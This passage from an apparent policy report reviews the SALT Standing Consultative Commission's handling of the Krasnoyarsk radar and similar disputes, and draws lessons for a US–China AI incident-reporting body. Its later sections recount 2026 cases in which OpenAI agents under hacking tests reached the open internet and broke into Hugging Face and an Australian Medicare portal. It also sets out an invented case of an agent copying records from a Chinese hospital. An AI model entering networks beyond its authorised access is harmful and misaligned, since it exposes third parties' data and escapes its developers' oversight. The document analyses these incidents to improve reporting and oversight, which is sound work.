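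| 24 August 1988 | Restrict the radar's beam so that it could only track objects in space, and let Americans inspect it | Refused |
| 24 August 1988 | Perhaps destroy it, in return for a joint statement of satisfaction with the treaty | Burns asked what the statement would mean, and Karpov dropped the subject |
| 30 August 1988 | Operate it jointly to track objects in deep space | Refused |
| Late 1988 | Give the site to Soviet scientists | Judged insufficient |
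| September 1989 | Dismantle it without conditions | Accepted |

Karpov asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union changed its position. By 30 August he was saying that he had no instructions to agree to the radar's destruction and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. The November 1987 paper had treated dismantling the radar's equipment as a last resort, to be offered only if both countries gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. That promise would have limited Reagan's missile-defence programme, and the Americans would not accept that limit to get a Soviet violation corrected.

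The review ended on 31 August without agreement. A week later a Soviet official, Yuri Roslyakov, had lunch with Edward Ifft of the American delegation. Roslyakov, who had already called the radar a stupid mistake, said that those responsible were dead and that the Americans could not expect a solution that humiliated Gorbachev. Ifft replied that Washington could not appear to give anything in return for the correction of a violation. Ifft (1988) recorded the conversation in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, where he also reported that some of his American colleagues had shown "undisguised glee" when the review failed.

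Ifft recommended working on a Soviet promise to dismantle the radar and a positive joint statement at the same time. He also wanted criteria for telling missile-defence radars from space-tracking ones. The criteria would give Gorbachev a "small fig leaf", and were worth having anyway because the lack of any in the 1972 texts had given the Soviets their cover story.

Secretary of State George Shultz discussed a similar bargain with Shevardnadze that September. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Shultz's advisers Nitze and Timbie proposed two criteria for the demolition. It had to remove the early-warning capability, and rebuilding had to take as long as the negotiators of 1972 had expected. Both antennas and the buildings that housed them would have to go, but the power supply and support buildings might stay. This was a fair remedy that let the Soviets salvage part of their investment,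 but Reagan left office before they accepted it.

Gorbachev told President George Bush in September 1989 that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that he implied the military had misled civilian leaders, and that they had needed time to learn the truth. That may be true of the early years, but Shevardnadze was one of the six officials behind the November 1987 paper, so by then he knew enough to consider dismantling the radar. *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports the first evidence of demolition in late May 1990, almost seven years after the radar's discovery.

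### Encryption and the SS-25

Two other disputes concerned SALT II, which the United States had signed but never ratified. The treaty limited encryption, but the Soviets encrypted nearly all test signals from new missiles, and the commission never got past arguing over which signals the Americans needed.

The charge was awkward because, after 1981, the United States was holding the Soviets to a treaty that it had itself declined to join. Countries that sign a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, but in 1981 the United States made clear that it would not ratify. The Reagan administration's report of January 1984, reprinted in McClure's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984), called the encryption a breach of a legal obligation before 1981 and of a political commitment afterwards.

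The Soviets had declared the SS-24 their one permitted new type of light ICBM, and they said the SS-25, a mobile missile, was not a new type. The treaty counted a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from an existing one's by more than 5 per cent, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant.

Existing missiles with a single warhead had to meet another test. The re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead down through the atmosphere, had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that the owner could not quickly add more warheads.

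The administration argued that the SS-25 was probably a prohibited new type of missile and that, even if it was not, its re-entry vehicle was too light to be allowed. In January 1984 the claim about the re-entry vehicle rested on data from one test. A year later the administration dropped the word "probably" from its claim that the missile was a new type. It also came to regard the violation as irreversible, because the Soviets could not unlearn what they had learned from the tests. In September 1985 the agencies advised Ellis to say so and not pursue the matter further. The Americans no longer had a remedy to ask for, so the commissioners had nothing to negotiate.

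### Public accusations and the end of the SALT limits

The 1984 report, which Congress had required, covered seven subjects, from chemical weapons to the notification of military exercises. It described Krasnoyarsk as "almost certainly" a violation, and the next report, in February 1985, dropped "almost certainly". Another followed in December. The individual findings were more careful than the administration's general claim of a pattern of Soviet noncompliance. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which contains Reagan's findings for a further report in early 1987, still calls the evidence on upgraded air-defence missiles insufficient to assess compliance.

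On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the Interim Agreement or SALT II. He gave Soviet noncompliance as the main reason. The Interim Agreement had expired long before, and SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. The Soviets asked for a special session of the commission, which met in July. The American delegation said the United States would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly. It also proposed mutual restraint, which the Soviets declined.

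The United States stayed within the SALT II limits until 28 November, when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles. Abandoning the limits punished the Soviets for exceeding them, but it meant the United States could no longer threaten to end its own restraint. The decision also left the commission with little to apply except the ABM Treaty and the 1971 agreement on accidental war.

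### Critics and defenders

Weinberger called the commission a carpet for Soviet violations and "an Orwellian memory hole". In March 1985, the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported considerable sentiment within the administration for scrapping it.

The dates of the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute do not support the charge that private talks hid violations. The United States discovered the radar in July 1983, challenged the Soviets in the commission and accused them publicly within the same year. Gertz's newspaper printed the commissioners' arguments in August 1985. According to Hansard (1986), Baroness Young told the House of Lords that the commission's proceedings were confidential, then added that the United States had received no satisfactory answer about the radar. The privacy rule evidently concealed very little. Weinberger would have had a better case had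 he said the talks were useless, since the Soviets kept building for four years after Ellis asked them to stop.

Graybeal and Krepon defended the commission in 1985 in *SCC*, whose subtitle calls it a "neglected arms control tool". They observed that neither side had chosen to use it to negotiate or amend agreements. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that Reagan's first administration played down the commission and failed to use it to resolve compliance disputes. The opinion article in the Los Angeles Times claimed that Weinberger had ordered Ellis to do nothing there except accuse the Soviets.

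The delegates' instructions partly bear this out. In 1985 the agencies told Ellis to avoid technical detail on Krasnoyarsk, and in 1988 the United States told the Soviets that the treaty review made the commission's second session of the year unnecessary. But the claim about Weinberger's order is too strong, because Ellis could respond if the Soviets offered significant new information. The commission could also still settle a narrow question when both governments wanted to. In June 1985 it produced the common understanding on air-defence radars, and by September the CIA director had seen no further cases of the activity that the understanding restricted.

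Better use of the commission would probably not have settled the Krasnoyarsk dispute in its first years. The Soviets had begun building before Reagan took office. Starodubov had a cover story to defend, and Ellis's detailed rebuttal did not move him. The defenders' argument is stronger for 1987 and 1988, when Soviet officials were looking for a way out and American delegates had orders to avoid technical discussion. Even then, a commissioner would have needed permission from Moscow that Karpov did not have.

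Publicity followed the commission's failure in some periods and helped cause it in others. Soviet secrecy and a decision to save money caused the breach. But the campaign against SALT began before the dispute. Everard describes the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group whose leading members took part in 479 broadcasts, press conferences and other public events between 1976 and 1979. Reagan belonged to it and appointed many of its directors to his administration. Soviet officials could reasonably have expected him to use any private admission against them.

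Once the accusation was public, retreat became more embarrassing. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Soviets determined not to give one. But public pressure also helped bring about a settlement. Shevardnadze told parliament that the radar had made Washington wary of signing further agreements, and Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic arms. Publicity probably made a quiet settlement harder in 1988 and an open one more likely in 1989.

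Some American officials also found an unsettled violation useful. CIA's *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense* complains that Reagan cited little besides the Krasnoyarsk radar when he explained in a speech why Soviet defences made his own missile-defence programme important. He would have lost his best example if the Soviets had demolished the radar.

### What a settlement needs, and what AI would change

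The two governments settled the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar once the Soviets wanted to save the ABM Treaty enough to give up the radar. The United States was less enthusiastic about the treaty, and in 1988 its delegates had orders to reject any statement suggesting that the treaty was working effectively. But the United States had said clearly what would correct the violation, and it accepted the correction when the Soviets made it.

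Governments could be just as tempted to leave a dispute over AI unresolved. An American administration seeking tighter chip controls might find a concealed Chinese incident more useful than a Chinese apology. Beijing could use a concealed American incident to argue that Washington cannot control its companies. Before raising a question, each government should therefore decide what correction it would accept. If its officials cannot agree on one, they probably want the accusation more than a settlement. An agreement on reporting incidents is also more likely to survive a dispute if both governments have already received useful warnings.

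AI differs most in how a breach can be remedied. Nitze and Timbie's criteria suited a radar because the United States could watch by satellite as the buildings came down, and a new one would take years to build. Neither criterion works for a disputed model, because its developer could start using a hidden copy the same day. Even if a government demolished the data centre, the developer could have moved the chips and the model out first. A breach involving a model is closer to the SS-25 case, because the developer keeps what it has learned.

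The two governments would have to accept changes in conduct that the other side can check at least in part. If a developer withdrew a dangerous model from sale, the other government could test this by trying to buy access, though this would not show that the developer had stopped using the model internally. If the developer had skipped required safety tests, it could run them in front of observers whom both sides accept. If a government had failed to report an incident, it could send the missing warning, explain the delay and correct the domestic rule that caused it. The developer could also suspend the disputed service during the investigation, much as Ellis wanted construction to stop.

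These remedies would be less humiliating if the agreement listed them in advance, because a government could then follow a routine procedure without confessing. It would also help to let a government blame a company, as Roslyakov blamed dead officials. The other side could accept this as long as the government also fixed the rule or supervision that had failed. Insisting on a public admission as well would satisfy critics at home, but it might delay a settlement by years, as it did with Krasnoyarsk.

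A settlement also needs someone with the power to abandon a bad position. Starodubov could not withdraw a story that the defence ministry wanted him to tell. Reagan raised Soviet noncompliance with Gorbachev in person in 1985 and 1986, but access to leaders was not enough by itself. Leaders also need an account of the facts from someone other than the people who made the mistake. An AI company would have a reason to minimise its own failure, and so would the agency responsible for supervising it.

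An AI agreement could therefore send any question still open after, say, 90 days to a named senior official in each capital. Both would receive the same file, with each side's evidence and replies, and each would have it checked by experts who work for neither the company nor the agency involved. The officials might still refuse to settle the question, but they could not later claim, as Shevardnadze did, that it had taken them years to learn the truth.

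## Keeping the body alive through political breaks

Every procedure described so far requires both delegations to meet, but rivals often stop meeting during a dispute. Washington and Beijing held one round of AI talks in 2024 and then let them lapse. The commission faced harder tests. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its work on SALT II. In November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles as new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe.

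### The two breaks of the 1980s

The commission's session numbers help to show whether it kept meeting. The first session opened in May 1973 and the 29th in October 1985. The required minimum of two sessions a year would have made 26 from 1973 to 1985, so the commission held three more than it had to. If it had skipped all of 1980, it would have needed five sessions beyond the minimum in the other twelve years. That is possible, since the two sides sometimes added special sessions, but it seems unlikely.

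In 1981 the pressure for a delay came from Washington. The Ronald Reagan Library's *Soviet Union*, a list of papers from the White House files, includes memos to Reagan from his national security adviser, Richard Allen, and his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, about postponing a session. The new administration had not yet settled its SALT policy and probably wanted more time before its delegates had to defend one.

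The commission held the second five-year review of the ABM Treaty in a session from 9 November to 15 December 1982, according to its communiqué (Standing Consultative Commission, 1982). Brezhnev died the day after the session opened, and the delegations continued it for another five weeks.

The 1983 break was wider, interrupting three sets of talks. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* (1984), the Soviets left the intermediate-range talks on 23 November and ended the last session of the strategic arms talks on 8 December without setting a date for another. A week later, the talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on conventional forces also adjourned without a date, though they resumed in March.

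That same month, the New York Times reported that Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, had taken a personal letter from Reagan to Moscow for the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, but had met no senior official who would accept it. The CIA's briefing file *NSC Meeting on START, 27 March 1984* (1984) contains the article and suggested talking points for the agency's director. The talking points list the commission among the official exchanges through which the Soviets were still conducting arms control.

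This is good evidence that Moscow had not abandoned the commission, though it does not show when any session took place. An American paper prepared for October 1985 refers to decisions made before each of the two preceding sessions. One was the spring 1985 session. If the commission kept to its usual pace, the other was in autumn 1984, several months before the two governments resumed missile talks. The commission therefore probably met during both breaks, and the evidence is somewhat stronger for the second.

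CIA analysts thought Moscow was refusing to move on the missile talks while showing interest in other subjects so that it could stand firm without being blamed for bad relations. Walking out of the missile talks also put pressure on the European governments that had agreed to host the American weapons. Leaving the commission would have brought no such pressure and might have weakened the ABM Treaty just when the Soviets needed it most, since Reagan had announced his missile-defence programme in March 1983.

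The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation seems to overstate the commission's importance by calling it a vital body in which the two sides stayed in communication when other diplomacy broke down. In early 1984, Reagan and Chernenko were also exchanging letters through official channels, and their diplomats were talking in both capitals.

The meetings achieved little at the time. Everard points out that the two sides signed no agreements in the commission during Reagan's first term. But the Los Angeles Times reported that they signed two in the spring session of 1985, a few months into his second term. They could do this quickly because they already had delegations, rules and half-finished texts. If the commission had lapsed in 1983, they would first have had to negotiate its return.

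### Special sessions were easier to refuse

Each commissioner had the right to call a special session, which worked in 1975 but failed in 1983. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting* reports that the United States asked for a special session on the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983 and the Soviets refused. The Americans had to wait for a date that suited Moscow to raise the most serious compliance question in the treaty's history.

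In 1986 the Soviets asked for a meeting to find out whether Reagan's announcement in May meant that he was formally renouncing SALT II. The Pentagon was opposed, partly because the Soviets had refused a US request to meet three years earlier. Reagan overruled the Pentagon, under pressure at home and from NATO allies who disliked his decision on the treaty. The two delegations, each led by a general, met for a few days in July to air grievances and did not expect to agree on anything.

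A regular session was already due that September, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), and it seems not to have required a presidential decision. A government that accepts a special session appears to concede that the other side has a serious complaint, but it can attend a scheduled session without conceding anything. This is probably why the regular sessions continued in years when the two governments argued over special ones.

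### The last decade

The commission kept meeting after the Soviet Union, one of its two members, broke up in December 1991. It held 21 sessions in the ten years after its special 31st session in July 1986, almost exactly its earlier pace, with the 52nd ending in June 1996. From 1993, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all took part as successors to the Soviet Union.

The main subject of these years was a gap in the ABM Treaty. The treaty limited defences against strategic missiles but not against shorter-range ones, like the Scuds that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, and it did not define the line between the two kinds of defence. The United States was developing faster and more capable defences against shorter-range missiles, and the Russians worried that these could also stop some of their strategic missiles.

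The delegations looked for a limit that each country could check by watching the other's tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission Session Ends* (1996) gives the first version. A country could have any short-range defence whose interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second, if it never tested them against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres.

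The two limits on targets describe much the same missile. On its most efficient path, a ballistic missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres reaches roughly 5 kilometres a second, while one with a range of 10,000 kilometres reaches about 7. A defence tested only against the slower missile would have little proven ability to stop the faster one.

Having five members made the work harder. By the end of the June 1996 session, all five had provisionally agreed on the text about slower interceptors and on a memorandum about which states would succeed to the treaty. The United States and Russia settled two other texts only after the Ukrainian, Belarusian and Kazakh delegations had left Geneva, and then had to bring those states into the agreement. The question of faster interceptors remained open, and in the meantime each side was to judge for itself whether its systems complied.

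Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin broke the deadlock on faster interceptors at a summit in Helsinki in March 1997. The commission turned their understanding into a text and closed its 55th session on 21 August. The commission's statement, in the Acronym Institute's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997), lists five completed documents on slower interceptors, faster interceptors, succession, exchanges of information and new rules for the commission. The limits on test targets also applied to faster interceptors, but the text did not specify whether such systems were permitted.

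This was the commission's most ambitious work since the 1970s. The Russian parliament approved the agreements in 2000, but they never took effect because Clinton did not send them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon the ABM Treaty.

The decisive talks then took place outside the commission. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology *ABM Treaty* describes American proposals in January 2000 for a protocol that would have allowed a missile-defence site in Alaska with 100 interceptors. Russia wanted to keep the treaty as it was. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group warned that several planned tests could violate the treaty, including one that would use ABM and other radars together. The commission had written rules on that kind of question in 1978. But by 2001 President George W. Bush wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, rather than find a way to test within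 it.

Bush and Vladimir Putin failed to agree when they met in Texas in November 2001. On 13 December Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty and the commission ended on 13 June 2002. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia.

The commission survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the walkout of 1983 and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but ended when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good. Its survival depended much less on how well the two governments got along than on whether both still wanted the ABM Treaty.

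### Three successors

Later arms treaties set up similar bodies, with different rules about when they had to meet.

| Body | Treaty | When it had to meet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Verification Commission | INF Treaty, 1987, banning ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | When either side asked | No sessions from late 2003 to November 2016; the United States left the treaty in August 2019 |
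| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START, 1991, cutting long-range weapons | When either side asked | Served until the treaty expired in December 2009 |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START, 2010, cutting them further | At least twice a year, unless both agreed otherwise | Meetings halted in 2022; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission shows what can happen when a body has no minimum number of sessions. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the commission soon ran out of routine work. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, but the commission did not meet about it until November 2016, thirteen years after its previous session. It met again in December 2017 and did not resolve the dispute. An earlier meeting might not have helped, because Russia denied the charge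 throughout, but if officials had been meeting twice a year, they would at least have had a regular session at which to raise it in 2014.

Under START, each side's inspectors visited the other's bases, and these visits regularly raised practical questions. The treaty's commission worked out the answers, so it had reasons to meet even when neither government was accusing the other of anything.

New START provided for inspections and required its commission to meet twice a year. The commission kept meeting after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, which suggested that the design was sound, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended the meetings. The two sides had stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they planned a session in Cairo starting on 29 November 2022 to discuss resuming them. Russia called it off the day before. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress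 that Russia had broken its duty to convene the commission, and in February Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty.

Russia's reasons had a good deal to do with the agenda. A session would have led toward letting American inspectors onto Russian nuclear bases, which Moscow no longer wanted. The United States was arming Ukraine, and Ukrainian drones had struck some of the airfields that housed Russian bombers.

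When Russia suspended New START, it kept one related commitment. Its foreign ministry said it would continue to notify the United States before launching long-range ballistic missiles, under a separate 1988 agreement. Neither country wants the other to mistake a test for an attack, and they can exchange the notices without meeting. This narrow duty to warn outlasted the commission that handled the two countries' other nuclear matters, which is relevant to an AI agreement built around warnings.

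### The maritime talks between Washington and Beijing

The closest US–China counterpart to these bodies is the series of talks held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministries signed in January 1998. Godek and Elmgren take these talks as their main precedent for an AI body. Naval and air officers discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft at annual meetings, in working groups, and at special meetings when both sides agree. The agreement set no rules of conduct, but in 2014 the ministries adopted a memorandum on safe behaviour at sea, which gave the officers a text to review.

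The agreement's first major test came in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September, in Guam.

Most of the later interruptions came from disputes unrelated to accidents. In January 2010 Beijing broke off military exchanges over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the maritime talks resumed that October. In December 2020 Chinese officers failed to join a scheduled video meeting after a dispute over its agenda. On 5 August 2022, days after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures, which included cancelling the maritime meetings and talks between senior commanders, and suspending cooperation on drug control and climate change.

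In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the maritime talks, and the officers met in Honolulu the following April, more than two years after their previous meeting. The talks continued under Trump, with sessions in Shanghai in April 2025 and Hawaii that November, so they were running normally going into 2026.

Beijing cancels these meetings to express displeasure because doing so denies Washington something it values, while China loses little. Washington has usually wanted the meetings more. American ships and aircraft operate close to China, and American officers want Chinese crews to behave predictably around them. Beijing would prefer the patrols to stop, and some Chinese officials fear that rules for safe encounters make the patrols easier to continue.

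A cancellation is also easy to reverse. It uses up no weapons and ends no commercial contracts, so Beijing can restore the meetings when it wants to show that relations have improved. Chinese officials have long treated military contacts as something the other side earns by respecting China's interests, especially on Taiwan, while American officials tend to describe them as a precaution that matters most when relations are bad. As long as this disagreement lasts, Washington will regard each suspension as reckless, while Beijing will regard it as ordinary diplomacy.

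### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A legal duty to meet has a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union generally kept to the SALT commission's regular sessions, but the Soviets refused a special session in 1983 despite the memorandum, and Russia refused one under New START in 2022. China has missed annual meetings that the maritime agreement calls for. The duty is still worth having because it lets the other government record an absence as a breach and keeps the body from slowly lapsing, as the INF body did, but governments probably won't honor it in a serious crisis.

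There is somewhat better evidence for fixing dates well in advance. Moscow and Washington argued about special sessions in the 1980s while the regular ones went ahead, although a scheduled date did not save the Cairo session. An AI body could fix both of the next year's sessions each December, so that neither government would have to decide during a quarrel whether to meet. The deadline for requested sessions would still be useful, but nobody should rely on it for an urgent case.

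The evidence that low rank helps a body survive political breaks is weak. Little-known officials or officers have run both the SALT commission and the maritime talks, with very different results. Low rank may even make cancellation more likely, because no leader loses face. Privacy does little to prevent cancellation either, since the government that cancels can announce it, as China did in 2022. But privacy can let delegates keep meeting without having to defend each session to their critics at home.

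Whether to separate the AI body from trade and chip disputes is harder to judge. The SALT commission survived the walkout of 1983 partly because it was not part of the missile talks. But Beijing linked the maritime talks to arms sales to Taiwan even though the two have no formal connection. Keeping AI with trade could also help, because officials who negotiate both subjects have a reason not to walk out while both governments want their tariff truce.

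However, that protection lasts only as long as the truce, which new chip controls could end at any time. With a separate commissioner and calendar, a failed trade round would no longer automatically cancel an AI session, though Beijing could still retaliate through the AI body. On balance, separation is the better choice, but expectations for it should be modest.

The strongest evidence is for choosing a subject that both sides need. Shared need fits the SALT commission's survival in 1983 and its end in 2002, the failure of the New START sessions, and the continued launch notices. But need is easier to see in hindsight than to measure in advance, and five or six cases cannot rule out other causes. A practical test is to ask what each government would lose in the month after it stopped attending, which for China in August 2022 was very little.

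An AI body could pass this test if both governments regularly received something from it. Each would have a reason to attend if the other's warnings about AI agents had helped its own country's hospitals or banks protect themselves. If only one country's models caused reportable incidents, or if the warnings contained nothing useful, the side that gained less would find it easy to cancel meetings.

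The agreement should require warnings whether or not the body is meeting, and duty officers who need no political permission should send them. Stopping the warnings when meetings stop would give a government more to lose by walking out, but the launch notices are a good argument against doing so. If warnings continue, a suspended session would delay revisions to the list of incidents and leave some compliance questions open, but a hospital threatened by an escaped AI agent would still be warned.

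The body could also do some of its work without a meeting. Under SALT, the commissioners could exchange written messages between sessions. An AI agreement could require each side to send its twice-yearly report and its answers to open questions by a fixed date, even if the session did not take place. A government could still refuse, but it would have to break a second obligation. The requirement would also give officials who wanted to continue the work a way to do so without a public meeting.

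## Taking an AI case through the procedure

A warning channel that stays open during a political quarrel helps only if each government has a warning to send. In two incidents in 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models got into other organisations' computers, and the company noticed days or weeks later. The dates of those incidents give some basis for estimating how long a case between the United States and China would take.

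### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in dates the main compromise to 11–13 July, during tests of its models' hacking skills. Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before it heard from OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and announced this on 21 July.

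OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that staff let an evaluation continue after an alert in June. A legal reporting duty that starts when a company "discovers" an incident would probably have begun on 19 or 20 July, almost two months after staff saw part of the underlying problem.

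The second incident took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated this to 18 June and said OpenAI had notified the government on 10 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Those dates are 84 days apart, or 83 in Australian time, because it was already 19 June there when the agent got in. The difference is trivial here, but an agreement with deadlines in hours would have to specify a time zone.

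In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the sequence:

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | To 10 September | At least 29 days |
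| From the email to the agency's first look at it | To 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From that first look to taking the portal offline | To 15 September | Four days |
| From then to telling the prime minister's office | To 19 September | Four days |

OpenAI found the case while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then reported it to a public inbox for security flaws that Services Australia, the responsible agency, checked once a day. The agency seems not to have noticed the access on its own. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, nevertheless complained that such reports must be prompt, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's was not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

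In the published sequence of events up to 19 September, a company in California wrote directly to an agency in Canberra, and the US government played no part. Under a US–China reporting agreement, the US government would first have to learn of the incident and then report it to China.

### An invented case: an agent in a Chinese hospital

In this invented case, the two governments have agreed to warn each other within 48 hours of learning that an AI agent from their country has gained unauthorised access to a computer in the other. They also have a body modelled on the commission, with regular sessions in May and November. On 1 March, an agent that an American company is testing enters a Chengdu hospital's network and copies some appointment records. The hospital keeps working normally.

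| Step | Time taken | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The company finds the access in its records | 20 days | 20 |
| It works out whose network this was and tells the US government | 14 days | 34 |
| The US government sends a warning | 2 days | 36 |
| Chinese officials reach the hospital | 2 days | 38 |
| The hospital checks its records and Beijing asks for clarification | 8 days | 46 |
| The US government consults the company and replies | 14 days | 60 |
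| The commissioners agree on a new procedure in November | About 200 days | About 260 |

These times are guesses, but they fall within the range of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face compromise about eight days after it began, and recorded the Medicare access up to 54 days after it happened. Fourteen days to identify the victim and report is about half the time OpenAI took to write to Services Australia.

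The company accounts for 34 of the 36 days before the warning, so a faster channel would make almost no difference. If a law required the company to report within 72 hours of finding the access, the warning would go out on day 25, but the 20 days before anyone at the company knew would remain. Washington would also have kept its promise, since it sent the warning within 48 hours of learning about the access. If Beijing complained that the hospital had waited five weeks, the commissioners would have to conclude that the text allowed the delay.

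A narrower agreement might not require the warning at all. In September, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. It would be hard to argue that a few hundred hospital appointments met that standard.

Suppose the hospital notices the intrusion on day 5, as Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Chinese officials would have traces of an attack from American computers and no warning from Washington. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway". If Beijing asked on day 7, American officials could honestly say they knew nothing about it. When they sent a warning on day 36, Beijing would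 probably suspect they had known all along.

But an early question from Beijing could also shorten the delay. OpenAI had to search billions of runs because it did not know what it was looking for. If Beijing named the hospital's network and the hour of the intrusion, American companies could search their records for that network alone. If the search took five days, Washington could confirm the source on day 12 instead of day 36. So the victim's government should ask early, even if it isn't sure the intruder was an AI agent, and the other government should have a way to make its companies search.

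### What Washington could tell Beijing

Beijing would probably want to know when the company and the US government each learned of the access, what the agent copied, whether it entered other Chinese networks, and whether anyone intended the access. The first question is the easiest because Washington can give both dates without revealing anything about the model. It should do so even if the dates embarrass the company.

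The company's records should show what the agent copied, and the company could tell the hospital directly. It could also promise to delete the copied data, though Beijing could not check that it had kept none.

Washington could say whether the agent had entered other networks only as far as someone had checked. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently, but only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the signs missed in May and June. A government that relied on a similar review could answer China's questions about that week but would have to rely on the company's account for the rest. Its reply should therefore state which dates and systems the investigators covered.

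Intention is the hardest of the four to settle. The company could show what task it gave the agent and when. It would help if the same agent had also broken into American computers, since a government rarely attacks its own hospitals to disguise an operation abroad. A quick warning is also some evidence of an accident, because an attacker would normally keep quiet. None of this is proof, because an intelligence service could use a company's test as cover for an operation, and Chinese officials would know that.

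Washington would be most reluctant to explain the security flaw that let the agent in. Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. If the company told the hospital's software supplier, American officials would have to assume that the Chinese state would soon know. This would matter mainly if American hospitals use the same software, because Washington would want them to repair the flaw first. The warning could instead advise the hospital to disconnect the affected system at once and leave the explanation until later. Services Australia similarly took its portal offline before repairing it.

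At the November session the commissioners could turn the experience into a procedure:

- A government that receives a question naming a network has its companies search their agents' records and replies within five days, even if they have found nothing.
- The first warning contains only the time, the network, whether the access is continuing and what to disconnect. A fuller account follows within 14 days.
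- Both sides use Coordinated Universal Time and send warnings to a desk with staff on duty day and night.
- The company keeps its records of the incident for at least a year.

Under their governments' instructions, the commissioners could agree on the contents of a message and on the duty desk. But the US government would need legal authority to impose the search and the preservation of records on a private company.

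### What companies have to report at home

Neither country appears to have a rule, as of late 2026, that would clearly oblige a developer to tell its national government about a case like the one in Chengdu. The nearest rules are these:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Main gap for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Excludes most intrusions that injure nobody |
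| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers to the state | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure to the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, once the agency's final rule applies | Covers attacks that an operator suffers, not ones its AI system causes |
| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Network operators to regulators, and in some cases the police | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | Covers only incidents above set thresholds, and harm abroad only doubtfully |
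| China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Providers of public services to the authorities | No fixed number of hours | Concerns illegal content and misuse by users, and excludes internal research models |

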